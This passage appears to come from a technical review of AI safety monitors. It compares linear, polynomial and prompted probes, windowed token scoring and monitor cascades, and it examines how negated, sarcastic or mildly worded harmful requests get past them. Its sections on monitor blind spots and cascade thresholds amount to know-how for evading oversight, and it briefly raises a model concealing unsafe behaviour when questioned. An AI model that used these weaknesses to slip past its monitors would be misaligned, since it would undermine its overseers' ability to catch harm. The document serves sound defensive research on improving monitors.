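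Softening a request's wording might also make the request itself milder. Karne checked this on the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. Judging the answers against the original request, two independent graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of them. This result doesn't show that a monitor should have been equally confident about both wordings. People with innocent reasons also ask about dangerous subjects indirectly, so even a monitor that judged intent as well as possible would be justified in scoring the softer wording somewhat lower.

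An intervention on Qwen3Guard, one of the text classifiers, suggests that blunt wording itself affects its verdicts. Karne measured the average change in the classifier's activations from indirect to blunt wording, then added it to the activations for indirect requests that the protected model had answered, without changing the text. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. The same change computed from harmless prompts raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. If the classifier relied only on intent, adding the difference between blunt and indirect harmless prompts should not have had such a strong effect.

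Indirect wording weakens the signs of harm in a request, but it doesn't reverse the meaning of the words and need not add anything that suggests a harmless reading. Sarcasm is a harder test because sarcastic praise uses favourable words to express criticism.

#### Sarcastic hate speech

Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026, *SarcasTraps*) ran that test on text classifiers for Turkish hate speech. They collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site, and three native speakers labelled each one for hate and sarcasm. They trained four versions of two smaller language models on existing hate-speech datasets, and also tested GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B without further training. The table gives the share of entries that each model flagged as hateful. The figures for harmless entries follow from the reported precision (the share of flagged entries that were hateful) and the share of hateful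 entries caught.

| Type of entry | Number | Trained classifiers | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, literal | 154 | 66% to 82% | 99% | 98% |
| Hateful, sarcastic | 94 | 29% to 40% | 82% | 76% |
| Harmless, literal | 124 | about 10% to 20% | 26% | 42% |
| Harmless, sarcastic | 107 | about 9% to 27% | 55% | 60% |

Sarcasm caused different errors in the two kinds of system. The trained classifiers missed most of the sarcastic hate, often when it was phrased as approval or mock praise. Their false alarms changed much less. The general-purpose models still caught most of the hate but flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, including political jokes and criticism. They may have treated the mocking tone as hostility towards a group.

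The rows don't correspond exactly to alarming and mild wording, since a sarcastic entry can contain insults and a literal one can be polite. The entries also came from searches under titles likely to attract hostility, so harmless entries often shared a subject with hateful ones. This makes the test harder and the false positive rates higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. Both general-purpose models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and newer ones might separate sarcasm from hostility better.

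None of these systems was a linear probe on a larger model's activations. The trained classifiers had all their layers tuned to the task, which should make them more capable than a probe, yet they still missed sarcastic hate. But they were small, and a probe on a large model could use a much better representation of the text's meaning.

False alarms on harmless text with alarming words are well documented, in text filters since at least 2018 and in linear probes across several model families. So are failures to detect harm that is worded indirectly. The claim that a linear harm probe would miss negated, sarcastic or attributed requests is still an inference from truth probes that inverted under "not" and text classifiers that missed sarcastic hate. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the truth probes' inversion disappeared a few layers higher, which is a reason to doubt the inference. To settle this,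 researchers would need to test a probe trained on plain requests, at each layer, on matched requests in which only the reversal determines whether the intent is harmful.

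## Monitor designs that can register a reversal

A linear probe can follow a reversal only if the activation it reads already represents the concept's value after the reversal. Other monitors may not depend on this. Some multiply numbers within an activation, some add a question that prompts the model to judge the text, some combine evidence from many tokens, and some pass suspicious texts to a larger model. Researchers built them mostly to improve accuracy or reduce computation, and the main tests don't include matched texts in which only a reversal determines the right answer. The case for each design therefore rests on how it works and on results from related tests.

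### Polynomial probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add products of activation values to a linear probe. For an activation $z$, the score up to the second order is

$$w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_i \sum_j W_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The double sum has a weight for every pair of numbers in the activation, so it can multiply them together, which a weighted sum can't. Suppose the activation contains only the word's valence $s$ and the sentence's polarity $n$. Setting $W_{12}$ and $W_{21}$ to ½ and every other weight to zero gives ½$sn$ + ½$ns$, which equals $sn$.

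| Phrase | $s$ | $n$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| not bad | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| bad | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| not good | +1 | −1 | −1 |

This probe classifies all four phrases correctly even if the model has never combined the word with the negation.

A full table of pairs would need about 29 million weights for Gemma-3-27B, whose activations have 5,376 numbers. Oldfield and colleagues replace it with 64 squared weighted sums:

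$$\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_r\,(u_r \cdot z)^2$$

Two squares are enough to compute the product $sn$, because $\frac{1}{4}(s+n)^2 - \frac{1}{4}(s-n)^2 = sn$. The second-order term then needs about 344,000 weights. The full probe also multiplies three, four and five numbers at a time and has about 1.4 million weights.

A probe that can represent the product won't necessarily learn it from affirmative sentences, because the word's valence alone fits their labels. The training procedure makes this worse by fitting the linear part first and then freezing it. The second-order term can then correct only the errors that remain, and if the training set has no reversals, none of those errors come from missing one. Polynomial probes therefore need negated examples just as linear ones do.

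Oldfield and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens in a prompt before multiplying anything. This brings "not" and "good" together even when the model represents them at separate tokens, but it can also remove the information about which word "not" applies to. "The acting was good and the plot was not bad" contains the same words as "The acting was not good and the plot was bad". If the activations held only each word's valence and the presence of "not", both sentences would have the same average, and no polynomial in that average could distinguish the praise from the criticism.

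#### Results on harmful prompts

The main test used WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get past safety measures. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

| Model | Linear probe | Fifth-order polynomial | Small neural network of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
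| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |

The polynomial probe's overall gains over a linear probe were small, at most 1.4 points, but accuracy improved more for some kinds of harm. In one layer of Gemma, it rose by almost 10 percentage points on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving stereotypes. On ToxicChat, a separate collection, the polynomial probe wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe.

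The polynomial probe still flagged some harmless ToxicChat prompts, including one that asks for an absurd, profane paragraph on why drinking and smoking before skydiving is a bad idea. The prompt mentions dangerous behaviour, but the requested paragraph would warn against it. Oldfield and colleagues consider the flag reasonable because the training data had stricter standards, and the profanity alone might have triggered it. The example shows only that multiplication doesn't guarantee that a probe will classify a prompt correctly.

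#### Early exits

To save computation, the probe can calculate its terms in order, convert the running score into a probability of harm after each one, and stop once that probability is below $\tau$ or above $1-\tau$. On Gemma, this often matched the accuracy of the full polynomial with little more computation than a linear probe needs.

An early exit could remove the benefit for reversed text. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the linear part assigns a 5% probability of harm to a mildly worded harmful request, the probe stops and never calculates the products that might have corrected the error. Calculating every term for every prompt would avoid this and still take very little compute, since the full probe has thousands of times fewer weights than a typical guard model.

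### Prompted probes

A model may not compute a text's composed value unless it needs that value. In the belief-tracking experiments by Prakash and colleagues, for example, the model looked up a character's belief only when a question mentioned the character. A *prompted probe* adds an instruction after the text that gives the model a reason to compute the value, then reads the activation after the instruction. Because the instruction comes last, the model can also take account of a reversal at the end of the text.

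Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested prompted probes on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. After each passage they added a question, such as whether it contained violence, told the model to answer yes or no, and trained a linear probe on the last token. These probes beat ordinary last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews, especially when there were few training examples. They also generalised relatively well from English training data to other languages.

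The film reviews are the most relevant because real reviews contain plenty of negation and some sarcasm. But Tillman and Mossing report results for all the reviews together, so we can't tell whether the question helped with the reversed ones. They also tried recording the highest value that each of many learned features reached across all tokens. With little training data, this did worse on reviews than probes that read only the last token. They suggest that the earlier tokens mostly added noise. Another possible reason is that the highest value preserves early praise that the reviewer later takes back.

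#### A control without content

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested which part of the instruction matters. They trained probes on three open models using 13 collections of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, always testing on a collection left out of training. The added text either gave an unrelated fact, told the model to read carefully, or told it to classify the input. One version of the classification instruction named the classes "malicious" and "benign", while the control named them "A" and "B" without explaining the letters.

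The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with adding nothing. The averages cover the nine collections that contain malicious prompts.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

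The meaningless labels worked about as well as the meaningful ones, and on Llama and Gemma the two were statistically equivalent within a margin of two points. If the gain came from prompting the model to work out what the user wanted, a label that named malice should have helped more than the letter A. David and Fomin conclude that the format of a classification task produces the better ranking, and they don't claim that the probe measures true harmfulness.

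This weakens the case for using prompted probes on reversed text, but an average over nine collections could hide a benefit on a small number of reversed prompts. Naming the real classes did help the probes catch more attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, although David and Fomin describe that measurement as noisy. A test could compare the two sets of labels on pairs of requests that differ only in negation or speaker.

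#### Cost and side effects

Tillman and Mossing convert each conversation to plain text before adding the question, so the model has to process the conversation again. David and Fomin add 29 tokens to a copy of the model's stored computations, read the probe and discard the copy. Their method doesn't change the user's answer and adds little overhead.

A probe that needs less computation may do just as well on ordinary attacks. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared two probes for requests about biological weapons. One read the model after an added question about harmful biological information, and the other took the highest value of a moving average of token scores. They performed about equally well, but in the paper's illustrative estimates, the first used 3% as much computation as the main model and the second used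 0.1%.

Text added to the input for a probe can also change the direction the probe has to detect. Poulis and colleagues found that ending the input with "Answer:" rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees, so developers need to train a prompted probe with the same text they will use in operation. Tillman and Mossing raise a more speculative risk. If training had led a model to conceal unsafe behaviour, the monitoring question might trigger the concealment. A probe that adds no text can't trigger it.

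### Evidence from several tokens

A monitor that relies on the highest token score can raise an alarm over a single word. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce this problem by averaging the score over a sliding window of tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* goes further. With $\bar z_t$ for the average score of the 16 tokens ending at position $t$, its training score for a whole exchange is the average of the eight highest windows:

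$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{top 8}} \bar z_t$$

On harmless training examples, the method also penalises window scores that vary widely, which discourages spikes at technical terms.

The paper reports a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a false positive rate of 1%. In one example, a science-fiction writer asks for help with invented disease names, including one based on Ebola. The earlier sliding-window probe flagged this request, but the new one didn't. The new probe is still a single linear layer, so it adds almost no computation.

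The improvement was smaller on a test designed to isolate the effect of alarming words. The researchers put 64 biological terms into 448 clearly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and typo corrections. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main tests, and the new method's AUROC was only 1.5 to 2.7 points above the earlier probe's on the two models reported. Most of the probes, including the new one, also flagged questions about strategy in a game where players spread a virus. Alarming words occur throughout such a conversation, so averaging over more tokens doesn't remove their effect.

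Even one short passage can meet the requirement for eight windows. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight of them can cover as few as 23 tokens.

#### Late reversals

A reversal can turn mild text harmful in its last few words. Suppose the last four tokens each score 8 and all earlier tokens score 0. The highest token score is 8. With 16-token windows, the final window averages 2, the three before it average 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the rest average 0. The training score is the average of the top eight windows, which is only 0.625. If the same four tokens were in the middle of a long text, the top eight windows would each average 2, so the training score would be 2.

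This disadvantage disappears once the text continues for seven more tokens, because eight windows then contain the whole remark. A monitor that keeps running while the model replies would soon reach that point, but one that reads only the user's message would not. In operation, the method uses a moving average that gives each new window score a weight of one tenth, which also slows its response.

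The opposite problem occurs when the end of a text makes the whole text harmless. For example, a message might quote a long threat and then explain that a moderator removed it. The scores of the eight highest windows stay high however much explanation follows. A moving average can fall again, but the monitor may already have stopped the conversation by then.

The training method used by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues lets a probe score the opening of an exchange as harmless even if later text makes the exchange harmful. When the probe scores text as it arrives, the method can't prevent the opposite error of flagging an opening that later text shows to be harmless, because a sincere threat and a quoted one get the same score until their wording differs.

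### Cascades in deployed systems

A *cascade* runs a cheap monitor on every input and a more expensive one on only some of them. Kramár and colleagues tested a design for Gemini in which a probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. McKenzie and colleagues also propose using a probe as the first filter.

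One of the Gemini tests uses synthetic attacks in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes explicitly malicious over several turns. The harmless comparison conversations also discuss cybersecurity but never turn malicious.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 63% | 8% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 5% | 75% |
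| Non-linear probe chosen for the cascade | 26% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 20% |

Averaging over the whole conversation dilutes late evidence, while taking the highest moving average catches it but also raises many false alarms. The chosen probe, which takes the highest value among several weighted windows, balances detection and false alarms better. But these attacks end with explicit wording, so they test whether a monitor can detect harm that comes late, not whether it can detect harm expressed in mild words.

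#### Anthropic's cascade

According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe in the company's production system screens all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a second stage. The system has no upper threshold that flags a text outright. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier, which reads the user's messages and the model's reply together. This helps when a user gives dangerous chemicals innocent names, because the reply may look harmless without the user's definitions.

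The system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all the target questions. They were free to use irony, quotation or negation, so the result is some evidence that no simple rewording reliably defeats the system. But the result covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it doesn't show how often the first-stage probe missed a reversed request that another safeguard then stopped.

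#### What reaches the second stage

How a cascade handles a reversal depends mainly on the words that remain visible. The table assumes a first-stage probe that follows the wording.

| Text | First-stage score | Two thresholds, as tested for Gemini | Escalation of all high scores, as at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quoted threat or a warning | High | Flagged without a second check | Second stage can clear it |
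| A harmful request presented as a joke or someone else's words, with alarming terms intact | High | Flagged without a second check | Second stage can confirm it |
| Any text with a mixture of alarming and mild wording | Middling | Language model decides | Second stage decides if the score is above the threshold |
| A harmful request in approving or mild words | Low | Cleared | Cleared |

Escalating all high scores is therefore the better design for quotations and warnings. However, United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that Anthropic's second stage gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%, so a confident error by the probe could still strongly affect the final decision.

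Neither design helps with a harmful request that gets a low score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get the weaker monitor to classify a prompt as safe with high confidence, the prompt never reaches the stronger one. A monitor that also processes the reply may still catch the harm, because a model that answers a mildly worded request may spell out the dangerous details. This is less likely when the harm lies in the user's own message, as with sarcastic hate speech.

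Developers can lower the first threshold so that more texts reach the second stage. The next table gives rough estimates, based on the bell-curve formula behind AUROC, of the share of harmful reversed texts that a probe would escalate if it also escalated 1% or 10% of harmless traffic.

| Probe's AUROC on reversed texts | Escalating 1% of harmless traffic | Escalating 10% of harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|
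| 0.91 | 33% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.08 | Under 0.001% | About 0.05% |

The first row uses the AUROC that Karne measured for indirectly worded requests, where the probe actually caught 43% at the 1% setting. The last row uses roughly the AUROC of Vicidomini's truth probe on negated facts, though nobody has shown that a harm probe inverts as badly. A lower threshold recovers much of what the cascade would otherwise miss if reversed wording only weakens the score. But if the wording inverts the score, almost none of the harmful texts would reach the second stage, however capable the larger model is.

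Sending a random sample of low-scoring traffic to the larger model would be a slow way to discover such an inversion. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a 1% sample of a million requests would contain about one harmful request. Developers could learn more by running matched reversed texts through the first stage before deploying it.
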